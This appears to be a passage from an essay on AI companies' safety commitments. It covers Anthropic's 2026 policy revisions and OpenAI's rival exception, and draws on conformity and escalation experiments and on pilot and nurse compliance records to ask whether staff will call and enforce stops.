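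The threshold for new biological weapons has become stricter in one respect and looser in another. It originally covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 and now includes comparable damage. But to meet it, a model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a capable team. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devoted five subsections to changes in the policy since the previous report. Anyone checking whether the company had kept its commitments would first have to establish which version of the policy applied.

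### Reporting a breach inside Anthropic

Anthropic employees who believe the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously or under their own names. The possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It must tell the board promptly about a substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk, and may tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to prevent current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

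In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and allowed staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to its changelog. That should help people who are unsure, since asking a question commits them to less than making an accusation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, said that research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the process, and that an external company's software handles anonymous reports. It stressed that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate rules that it had not published.

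The narrow scope has mattered more since the 2026 rewrite. Under the earlier promise to pause, an employee could report that Anthropic had gone ahead without the required safeguards. Now the company can often comply by describing the danger and explaining why it is proceeding, so an employee who considers that decision reckless may have no breach to report. The annual outside review also examines only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Nothing in the scaling policy suspends a launch while the company investigates a complaint.

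Fewer people can now check the full evidence, too. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to the complete Risk Report. It now guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic gave its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons. Two hundred is still far more people than most companies would allow, but an employee outside the group cannot know whether the redacted passages would answer her concern.

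### The argument for the 2026 change

Anthropic expects other developers to continue if it pauses, so those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It argues that a pause would then prevent little harm and would leave the company unable to do safety research at the frontier. Thresholds might have solved this by alerting governments and other companies to the danger, but they proved too ambiguous. Anthropic therefore decided to promise only what it expected to achieve alone.

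When Anthropic acted on the prediction about rivals, it noted that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had some grounds for pessimism, having seen governments act slowly and policy in the United States shift towards competitiveness and growth. But a company's rules also affect what its rivals do. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Withdrawing a promise could likewise discourage rivals, and GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

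OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model that November, which is further evidence that some companies will stop. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Both delays were short and both companies were under public pressure, so these cases do not prove that rivals would join a long pause. They do suggest that a brief pause can do less commercial harm than opponents of pausing fear.

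If rivals really would continue, the case for a pause is weaker the more of the damage they would cause anyway. In the earlier invented example, a pause that cost $500 million and could prevent $10 billion of damage was worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeded 5 percent. If rivals would cause 90 percent of that damage regardless, the pause could prevent only $1 billion, and the probability would have to exceed 50 percent. If they would cause 20 percent of it, the threshold would rise only to about 6 percent.

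For weapons advice that several companies' models can give, the high figure may be realistic. It is much less realistic for harm that comes from one company's own systems, such as an agent escaping during a test or a thief stealing a model that nobody else can match. A rival's recklessness does not make that model safer. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it kept a duty to delay when it is clearly in the lead. It went further in the first version of its policy, writing in a footnote on the risk of a "race to the bottom" that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Under the newer policy, the question is whether a pause would make the world safer. In the footnote, Anthropic treated endangering people as wrong even when others do it too, so better forecasts about competitors would not settle the disagreement between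 the two versions.

Ambiguous thresholds are a weaker reason to give up the promise. The ambiguity was real. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. But the 2025 rule already required safeguards whenever the company could not rule the capability out, and Anthropic said it had taken this precautionary approach. It complained that a company's private uncertainty does little to persuade others to act. That explains why thresholds failed to build agreement across the industry, but it is not a reason for Anthropic to stop applying them to itself.

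The new standard is also ambiguous. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and acknowledges that companies' ideas of a good assessment may differ greatly. Someone calling for a stop could once cite the absence of proof, but must now persuade the decision-makers that their own argument is not strong enough.

The best argument for the change is that companies honor commitments they can realistically meet. Anthropic feared that the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest level of security against state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. GovAI concluded that,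 on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice.

Anthropic has since met some of its published goals. It launched its security research projects by April 2026, and in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The original target for that system was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of meeting it, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Voluntary goals can therefore produce difficult work on time. But neither goal required Anthropic to withhold a product, so meeting them is little evidence about whether a company would keep a flexible promise to stop.

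The older, binding rule also produced results. Anthropic credited it with pushing the company to develop better filters for its ASL-3 safeguards, which it did "at reasonable costs". The record shows that Anthropic met strict requirements when they were manageable and withdrew others before it had to find out what meeting them would take.

The rule changed what Anthropic built and when it applied safeguards, so critics would go too far if they argued that a rule its author rewrites as soon as it starts to bind was never a constraint. They could cite the insider exclusion, which came in the month that ASL-3 took effect, and the withdrawal of the pause clause as models approached the next thresholds. But Anthropic announced from the start that it would revise the policy, and it changed the pause clause openly, before a declared breach. A fairer criticism is that the promise bound the company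 only up to a certain level of sacrifice, which nobody outside could know in advance. Callers need the promise most when keeping it would require more than that.

Anthropic may be moving back towards rules on the pace of its work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap proposed a new framework on how quickly AI development proceeds, to add to its policies on releasing dangerous models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the danger depends partly on whether companies are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. That fits poorly with the view that one company's restraint achieves little, although it is consistent with wanting a law that would restrain every company.

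### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI reasons similarly but commits to more conditions before relaxing its requirements. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, the danger to the world rises whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of it. OpenAI may then lower its requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming that the release has happened, not on a prediction that it will. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

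A caller could use these conditions to ask for evidence of the rival's release, or to object that OpenAI had made no announcement. But OpenAI itself judges whether the added risk is meaningful, and no rule requires the board to approve the exception. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must both agree before the company relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals.

The requirement to remain more protective is also weaker than it looks. If the other developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. If several companies adopted the same exception, the least careful developer would set the baseline for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company could truthfully say that its own small reduction added little risk, even if the reductions together added a lot.

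Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI formally using the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. A colleague who wants to launch can therefore cite competitors' models in an ordinary review, where OpenAI does not have to announce that it has lowered its standards. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, that argument cannot change whether a model counts as High in biology, but it can change how much protection the group thinks a High model needs.

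## Experiments: dissenting from a group and keeping to a stopping rule

Even when a framework names a caller and a decider, the caller has to contradict her colleagues and the decider has to apply a rule that has become expensive to follow. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on conformity since the 1950s and on failing projects since the 1970s. The conformity experiments, and related ones on obedience, are relevant to the caller, and those on failing projects are relevant to the decider. Researchers can change one circumstance at a time in a laboratory, such as whether a dissenter has an ally or who wrote the stopping rule, which is almost impossible in a company.

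### One person against a unanimous group

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, investigated when people keep to their own judgment under group pressure and when they give in. Students in a group took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as another line. Only one of them was a real participant. The rest were actors who had agreed to give the same wrong answer on certain trials, and the participant heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

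The session had 18 trials, and the actors answered wrongly on 12 of them, according to FORRT's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter from a group that promotes reproducible research. When the actors were right, participants were right 99 percent of the time. When the actors were wrong, participants followed them 32 percent of the time, and three quarters of participants did so at least once. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, give a slightly higher figure for Asch's work, 36.8 percent across 123 participants. By either count, people gave the correct answer most of the time, even when everyone else disagreed. But Asch described a typical dissenter who grew more worried as the disagreements continued, paused before answering, and spoke in a low voice or smiled with embarrassment.

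When one actor gave correct answers, the participant followed the majority only 5 percent of the time, FORRT reports. In one of Asch's variations, this ally announced after a few trials that he had an appointment with the dean, and left. Participants then made some errors, but fewer than when the ally stayed and joined the majority, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study*. An evaluator whose ally resigns might therefore hold out better than one whose ally changes sides during the launch meeting. In another variation, all the actors began with correct answers and gradually changed to wrong ones. Participants could stay independent as long as one other person still disagreed with the group.

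In the volunteer's dilemma, a second willing person makes it more tempting to stay silent, but Asch's participants could not leave the task to the ally because they had to answer aloud when their turn came. A company can create the same condition by asking every evaluator for a written judgment before the launch meeting. Nobody can then rely on someone else to object. If the company circulates the answers, each doubter also learns whether she has an ally before she has to speak.

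### Paying people to be right

Asch's participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so perhaps they agreed with the group because the answer did not matter to them. Franzen and Mader tested this on 210 people at the University of Bern in 2021. Each participant sat among five actors and judged ten sets of lines. On six of the sets, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Every participant received 20 Swiss francs for attending, and about half could also earn one franc for each correct answer.

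Without the bonus, participants gave the wrong answer 33 percent of the time on those six trials, much as in the 1950s. With the bonus, they did so 25 percent of the time, so a small payment reduced conformity but did not come close to eliminating it. Among unpaid participants, the share who answered wrongly ranged from 10 percent on one set of lines to 47 percent on another.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same people five political questions, which had no correct answers and carried no bonus. When the actors said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed. When the actors said the opposite, only 29 percent of participants said that unions should have more power. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Many judgments in safety frameworks are more like these questions than like comparing lines. For instance, whether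 a model could replace an entry-level researcher depends on what one thinks such a researcher does.

The effect of incentives may also depend on how hard the task is. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified figures they had seen, in the presence of two actors who gave the same wrong answer. Some could win $20 by being among the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. In an online experiment by Bhanot and Williamson, paying people for correct answers to trivia questions also made them choose the most popular answer more often.

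These results are understandable because other people's answers to a hard question are evidence, and someone who badly wants to be right has a reason to use them. Doing so is sensible if the others judged independently but a mistake if they were copying one another, as in an informational cascade. The experiment by Baron and colleagues was small, and other researchers have found different effects of payment, so the pattern is uncertain. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that evaluators will become more independent just because their managers tell them how much depends on the result.

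### Refusing and reporting

Participants in the line experiments could show independence just by answering honestly, but a caller must often also refuse to do something, or report it to somebody who can stop it.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, a scientist told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) describe the aim as finding conditions in which most adults would comply while saying that they disagreed. Companies can have the same problem if staff express doubts about a launch but keep preparing it. In one of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and most of the real participants then refused as well. The actors had shown that a person could stop without anything terrible happening to them. Engineers might likewise refuse to start a training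 run if two of their colleagues declined first.

In an experiment published in 2012, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange added the option of reporting the experimenter to a higher authority. He told students that sensory deprivation had harmed earlier volunteers, then asked them to write an enthusiastic statement to persuade others to join a study of it. Of 149 participants, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. Most of those who did not comply therefore did nothing to stop him from asking someone else.

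The researchers described the situation to another 138 people and asked what they would do. Only 4 percent expected to comply, and most said they would report the experimenter. They were probably sincere, but they were only imagining the scene and did not have to disappoint the experimenter in person. An AI company that asks its employees whether they would report a breach of its framework should expect them to overestimate their willingness too.

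There is little evidence that a company could find a good caller by selecting for character. Bocchiaro and his colleagues found no significant differences in personality or background between people who complied, refused and reported. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and found that only openness was clearly associated with less conformity. Character may still matter, since the first study had fewer than 15 people who reported to compare with everyone else, and the second used very short questionnaires. But having an ally changed behaviour far more than any trait the researchers measured, and a company can provide an ally more easily than it can identify who is courageous.

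### From strangers to colleagues

Most of these participants were students who did not know the other people in the room and had no reason to expect to see them again, so a dissenter risked only an awkward half hour. An evaluator who calls for a stop may have to work for years with the people whose launch she delayed, and some of them may decide whether she is promoted. Experiments of this kind cannot measure how much that would deter her.

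Franzen and Mader left open whether pressure to conform is stronger among people who know each other or whether friends find it easier to disagree. A Bosnian version of Asch's experiment gives some reason to expect stronger pressure among colleagues. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that the participants in that experiment, political science students, conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Employees of an AI company who share a mission and an office are presumably closer to that case than to a group of strangers.

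Financial incentives are also different in a company. The students in Bern earned a franc for contradicting a mistaken group, so the honest answer was also the one that paid. An employee with shares may gain money if the launch goes ahead and lose money if it is stopped. The amounts also differ by several orders of magnitude, and the experiment did not test how participants would answer if they could earn a year's salary by agreeing with the group's mistake.

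The laboratory could also make people look more timid than they would be at work. Bocchiaro's students had little time to decide, no job that required them to report misconduct, and nobody to consult. A company's named caller has a duty to speak and usually has days to find support, so the 9 percent should not be used to estimate how many employees would report a breach. Records of pilots and nurses acting on fixed triggers are a better guide to that. The experiments are more useful for comparing circumstances, because participants with and without an ally were otherwise in the same position.

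### Why deciders stay with a failing project

Once someone has made the call, the decider has to judge a project that she may have started herself. Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) reports the classic experiment on this. Business students played executives at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would receive research money, while others inherited that choice from someone else. Some students then learned that the chosen division had done badly, and had to divide a second sum between the two. Those who had made the first choice themselves put about 65 percent of the new money into the failing division, more than those who had inherited it. Staw argued that people put in more to avoid admitting that they had been wrong. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

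Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which people had chosen a division that then failed, and their 96 participants gave it 46 percent of the money, which is not escalation. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found that they simply invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's record of replications of *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists that result as a failure and a 2022 replication as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which registered its methods in advance, found partial support. Personal responsibility therefore looks like a less dependable cause of escalation than the original experiment's fame suggests.

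Optimism may matter more. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) pointed out that people who choose a project usually also believe in it, and that earlier experiments had not separated the choice from the belief. They gave participants a case about a company that might launch a new product. Some participants were closely involved in the launch decision and others only slightly. All of them later received disappointing results and figures showing that the company would do better to put its money elsewhere.

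Participants who had been closely involved were more likely to continue. But so were those with little involvement who had formed a good opinion of the product at the start, and once the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs, involvement had no further effect. Early optimism led participants to judge the product's poor market share and growth more favorably than the figures justified, and to give less importance than before to any factor on which the news had been bad.

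An AI company's leaders could do both of these things in good faith. If they expected a model to be safe, they might read an alarming test result as a borderline one, and then decide the test was never very informative. Colleagues can reinforce this tendency. Chong and Syarifuddin found that project managers kept pursuing losing projects when they felt pressure to conform.

If optimism is the cause, replacing the decision-maker with another executive who shared the original hopes may achieve little. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommended giving the decision to someone with no earlier beliefs about the project, and also suggested making managers write down how they might be wrong. Their evidence came from one laboratory study in which even the less involved participants had some part in the first decision, so responsibility may still have an effect of its own.

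### Stopping rules and new deciders

The closest experimental parallel to an if-then commitment is a rule, set at launch, for dropping a product that does badly. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested such rules on senior executives, who tended strongly to continue with failing products. The researchers then compared five ways of helping them stop.

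Better information made little difference, and neither did having the executives set their own stopping rule at launch. *Stuck in the Past*, by two of the same researchers, recalls that some executives ignored the rule they had stated. Two other methods worked best, though neither removed the bias entirely. In one, the executives committed themselves at launch to a rule chosen for them. In the other, a new person decided whether to continue or stop, which reduced the bias slightly more.

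The thresholds in a company's safety framework are fixed for an evaluator who joins later, but for a chief executive who approved them and can approve changes, they are more like a rule he set himself. Executives in the experiment overrode that kind of rule. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval for any change, so his position is somewhat closer than that of OpenAI's chief executive to the position of the executives whose rule came from outside.

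Evidence from working organisations also supports handing the later decision to someone new, though less firmly. Most earlier research had used students, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the advice in a functioning organisation. They found that separating the first decision from the later one helped only under some conditions. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which new decision-makers reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

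A third approach leaves the same person in charge but changes what she has to answer for. Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that people escalated less when they had to justify how they reached a decision, and tended to escalate more when they had to answer for how it turned out. But when Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with materials as close as possible to the original, the effects did not appear, and FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as a failure. The experiment is therefore no longer a strong reason for AI companies to require a written account of the reasoning behind every release, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

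### When the result only just misses

Stopping rules can also backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave MBA students a version of the product case that Boulding and Biyalogorsky had used, but told only some of them that the product had to hold at least 25 percent of its market. Two years after the launch, all of them learned that its share had slipped to 23.75 percent. Under the rule, they should have stopped, yet 72.6 percent of the students given the rule chose to continue, compared with 50.8 percent of those without it.

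In a second study, Liang lowered the minimum share to 10 percent, stated that the company should end the project if the product fell below that, and set the product's share at 9.5 percent. The table shows how many students in each group chose to continue.

| Market share and decider | With a stopping rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 23.75%, managed the launch | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75%, new to the project | 68.8% | 35.5% |
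| 9.5%, managed the launch | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5%, new to the project | 56% | 25% |

The rule had little effect on people who had managed the launch, and the differences in their rows could easily be chance. It affected newcomers the most, cancelling much of the benefit of bringing in a new decider. Newcomers without a rule compared the product with the company's original hopes and usually gave up on it. Those who had a rule compared it with the minimum instead, found it a point or so short, and thought the target was within reach.

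Liang did not test products that missed the minimum by a wide margin, so these results don't contradict the earlier finding that a fixed rule can help. They do show that such a rule is predictably weak when a result is close to the line. If a model scores slightly above a danger threshold, its developers will be tempted to treat the threshold as a target and propose a little more safety training and another test. A framework can prepare for this by stating that a narrow crossing still counts and by limiting retests. A rule-out standard also helps, because a score near the threshold, on either side, is weak evidence that the danger is absent.

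A rule can make people stop more often without improving their decisions. *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), noted that in all the earlier tests of remedies, abandoning the project was the right answer. Researchers therefore counted any fall in investment as an improvement, and a remedy that made people abandon good and bad projects alike would have looked successful. In an AI company, a rule that often stops harmless models will lose the support of the staff who have to obey it.

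### If-then plans and changed minds

Psychologists have much more encouraging evidence about a different kind of advance rule, the implementation intention, which is a personal plan in the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X". Someone who wants to exercise more might decide, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." The plan ties the action to a cue, so she notices the moment and acts without deliberating again.

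Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one.

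The estimates have since shrunk. The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions* gives the main figures from a 2024 synthesis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer. The overall effect was 0.36. The effect on behaviour change was 0.27, which would put the average planner ahead of about 61 percent of non-planners. One correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the overall effect to 0.15, which would put the average planner ahead of about 56 percent. Plans worked better when they had a proper if-then form, when people had rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

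*Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) tested such plans in groups with a failing project. In the first study, 39 groups of three students each acted as a city council committee building a kindergarten. In each round, the students received news about the project, discussed it and agreed on how much of the budget to invest. The news was all good in the first round, mixed in the second and mostly bad in the third, by which time the kindergarten had opened and there was oil in its sandbox.

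All the groups adopted the goal of making the best investment decision, and all knew a technique for doing so, which was to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions. They differed only in how they had phrased the technique to themselves. Some had told themselves that they wanted to judge this way, while others had told themselves that *if* they were about to make an investment decision, *then* they would judge this way. Only the if-then groups reduced their investment as the news got worse.

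In the second study, with 46 groups, those with an if-then plan kept their spending steady after the bad news, while groups with only the goal and groups with no instructions increased theirs. The evidence was weaker this time. In the last round, the if-then groups clearly spent less than the groups with no instructions, but their difference from the goal-only groups could have been due to chance.

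A short sentence learned in advance restrained a group of students, while a stopping rule that executives had written for themselves had very little effect. The main reason is probably that the two rules asked for different things. The students had promised to look at the evidence in a certain way. When the bad news came, they still wanted to make the best decision, and the plan reminded them how. The executives had promised to give something up, and by the time their rule applied, many still believed in the product and no longer wanted to do what the rule required.

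The definition of an intention suggests the same explanation. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) describe intentions as the end of deliberation about what to do. An if-then plan takes the intention as settled and helps with the remaining obstacles, such as forgetting, being distracted or missing the moment. A launch meeting reopens the deliberation. If a chief executive has concluded that the threshold was badly chosen, a better reminder will not restore the intention behind his plan. This account fits the finding that plans work best for highly motivated people, but no experiment has tested it directly by giving the same plan to people whose wishes have changed and people whose wishes have not.

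Small samples may also explain part of the clash. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each of two groups. That is about 38 per group for the 2006 estimate of 0.65 and about 220 per group for the newer estimate of 0.27. Recruiting that many senior executives would be hard. A rule that managers set for themselves could have a real but modest benefit that an experiment of ordinary size would miss.

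Even in the kindergarten study, no group ended its project. The students knew that continuing as planned would take half of the available budget, and no group in either study invested less than that. Wieber and colleagues considered this reasonable because nothing in the scenario indicated that the project was doomed and low spending kept the option open. Slowing down was therefore acceptable in their experiment, but it would not satisfy an AI company's commitment to halt. The company's staff may still be tempted to invent a compromise between halting and continuing.

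If-then plans therefore suit callers better than deciders who have changed their minds. An evaluator who wants to speak up but fears she will hesitate could resolve that if a model's final biology score crosses the threshold, she will send the result to the safety committee the same day, before discussing it with the launch team. If she and a second evaluator agreed to do this together, each would also have an ally. For a chief executive who no longer believes in the threshold, the better-supported remedies are a rule he did not write and cannot change, or a different person to apply it.

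## Workplace records: how often pilots, nurses and crews act on a fixed trigger

Airlines, hospitals and industrial firms gave their staff if-then rules long before AI companies wrote any. A pilot must abandon a landing that has gone outside set limits, a nurse may call an emergency team to a doctor's patient, and a worker may stop a job that looks dangerous. Unlike the strangers in most conformity experiments, these people must keep working with the same colleagues afterwards. The triggers also occur often enough for researchers to count how many times staff act on them.

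### Landings that pilots should abandon

In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing, climbs away and tries again. Airlines require one when an approach is unstable below a set height. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reprints the criteria of the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent air accidents. The aircraft must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. To count as stable, it must be on the correct path, with landing gear and flaps set, suitable engine power and all checklists finished. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and it should descend no faster than 1,000 feet a minute.

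Most of these limits are numbers that both pilots can read from their instruments. One pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out deviations. A first officer who is monitoring may therefore have to contradict the captain a few hundred feet above the ground.

About 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and in 95 to 97 percent of those cases the crew lands anyway. So out of 10,000 approaches, about 350 to 400 should end in a go-around, but only 10 to 20 do. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) describes the problem as decades old, and in August 2026 Britain's aviation regulator warned that crews were continuing a growing number of unstable approaches to landing. But a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis privately that their crews complied almost 100 percent of the time. If they are right, an airline can change a low compliance rate.

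The foundation commissioned an online survey of 2,340 pilots to find out why crews land after an unstable approach. Each pilot described either a recent go-around or a recent unstable approach that ended in a landing. If a pilot had done both, the researchers chose at random which to ask about, so differences between the two randomly chosen groups should not reflect differences in character. The table shows their average answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

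| | Described a go-around | Described an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Felt able to fly a go-around well | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Agreed with the company's rules | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Later thought the decision was wrong | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |

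Pilots who landed had seen less danger in the approach than pilots who went around, and had heard less from their colleagues. Somebody prompting the crew to go around was remembered by 56 percent of those who did, against 13 percent of those who landed. Fewer than half of those who landed had discussed a go-around at all. They did not lack confidence in the manoeuvre or disagree more with the rule. Fear of punishment explains very little, since hardly any pilots thought their company reprimanded people for going around. Those who landed rated peer pressure as a stronger influence than company pressure, although both ratings were low.

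The survey cannot show how many crews would have gone around if someone had spoken up. The go-arounds tended to happen in worse conditions, with more wind shear and poorer visibility, and a pilot who has landed safely may remember the danger as smaller than it seemed at the time. Still, the pattern fits Asch's finding that a single ally makes dissent much easier.

Of the 128 managers in a companion survey, only 32 percent said they knew how often crews across the industry complied. Those who offered a figure guessed 20 percent on average, about seven times the true rate. Managers who estimated their own airline's rate put it at 34 percent. Most managers who opened the survey never finished it, and Blajev and Curtis suspected that those who did were more concerned than their peers. The managers most worried about the problem were more likely to hold posts in which they could recommend changes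 but not make them, a position similar to that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

### Whether the rule is too strict

Pilots have a reasonable defence, because nearly all landings from unstable approaches end safely. Go-arounds also carry some risk. In the survey, pilots reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Perhaps experienced crews can tell when an unstable approach is harmless, even though the rule still requires a go-around.

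Data for 2024 and 2025 in the UK CAA's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) indicate that an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, is 80 to 100 times more likely when a crew continues an unstable approach. The regulator called the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can take each uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable.

A pilot and a regulator can reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe to land from an unstable approach, because one pilot makes too few landings to reveal the danger. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one landing in 100,000 ends badly after a stable approach, and one in 1,000 after an unstable approach. A pilot who makes 300 approaches a year, 4 percent of them unstable, could land from every unstable one and expect a bad outcome from those landings about once in 83 years.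 A regulator overseeing a million landings a year, with the same share of unstable approaches, would see about 50 bad outcomes a year, 40 of them after unstable approaches.

AI companies are in a worse position than either. Each releases only a few major models a year, so its staff may see several doubtful results pass without harm, and nobody has a large set of past releases to compare them with.

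The danger posed by unstable approaches remains uncertain. In the foundation's older data, they were a factor in 66 percent of approach and landing accidents, but IATA, the airlines' trade association, puts the figure at 26 percent for 2016 to 2020 in *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022). Just over half of the accidents in which an aircraft left the runway followed an approach that was stable until landing, so perfect compliance at 500 feet would not have prevented them.

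The rule could also be right in principle but set at the wrong height. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues from the US aviation regulator and NASA, reports simulator tests of this. Airline pilots had to land on a wet runway in turbulence, starting from unstable positions that would normally require a go-around. Pilots who started from 500 or 300 feet had time to correct most errors, and their touchdown point shifted by at most about 100 feet along the runway and 2 feet sideways. From 100 feet, the shifts reached about 500 feet and 20 feet. The researchers proposed letting crews correct an unstable approach down to 300 feet but requiring a go-around if it was still unstable there.

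Crews might be more likely to respect a limit they regard as the real one. But the UK CAA warned that lower gates for visual approaches can produce more rushed approaches and leave less time to decide. All but two pilots in the first experiment were satisfied with their airline's existing criteria, and half of the 24 who tried the new criteria wanted to change the 300-foot height.

In the last experiment, pilots were free to go around, and they abandoned 54 percent of all approaches and 73 percent of those in which the speed was out of limits. They had no passengers or schedule and knew that the researchers were interested in unstable approaches. The gap between these rates and the 3 to 5 percent on real flights suggests that most pilots can recognise the trigger and fly the manoeuvre, but that something about ordinary operations stops them.

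The researchers examined the rule in a way worth copying. They used a simulator, where nobody could be hurt, to study what happens when pilots break the rule, and they published the results before proposing a change. An AI company that thinks a threshold is too cautious has no simulator for a biological attack, but it could at least test a proposed threshold before it has a model waiting for release.

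### Calling an emergency team to a doctor's patient

Patients who have a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward often show abnormal vital signs beforehand, and often get help too late. Many hospitals therefore set up a medical emergency team from intensive care and let ward staff call it when a patient's vital signs cross a stated limit. To call the team, a nurse does not need the treating doctor to agree that the patient is in danger.

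*A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* describes how this worked in one hospital. Staff displayed the criteria on every ward. A call went out by pager and over the hospital's public address system, and brought an intensive care doctor and nurse with resuscitation equipment. The hospital also encouraged the medical registrar on duty for admissions, a doctor in specialist training, to come if available. A nurse who called was therefore telling everyone in the building, including the patient's own doctor if present, that the patient needed help from another team.

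*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the largest early test of such teams, a trial in 23 Australian hospitals. The investigators randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Over six months, they counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Hospitals with the new teams made more emergency calls but had no fewer of these events, according to a summary on PSNet, a US government patient safety resource.

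One likely reason is that staff called the teams too rarely. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, an appraisal of the trial, notes that staff referred only a minority of the patients who met the calling criteria, even though the criteria were liberal and the teams were highly skilled and came promptly. It adds that 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a benefit. Although the trial therefore does not show that the teams were useless when called, it shows that staff can have a written trigger, formal permission and a willing responder and still make no call in most cases.

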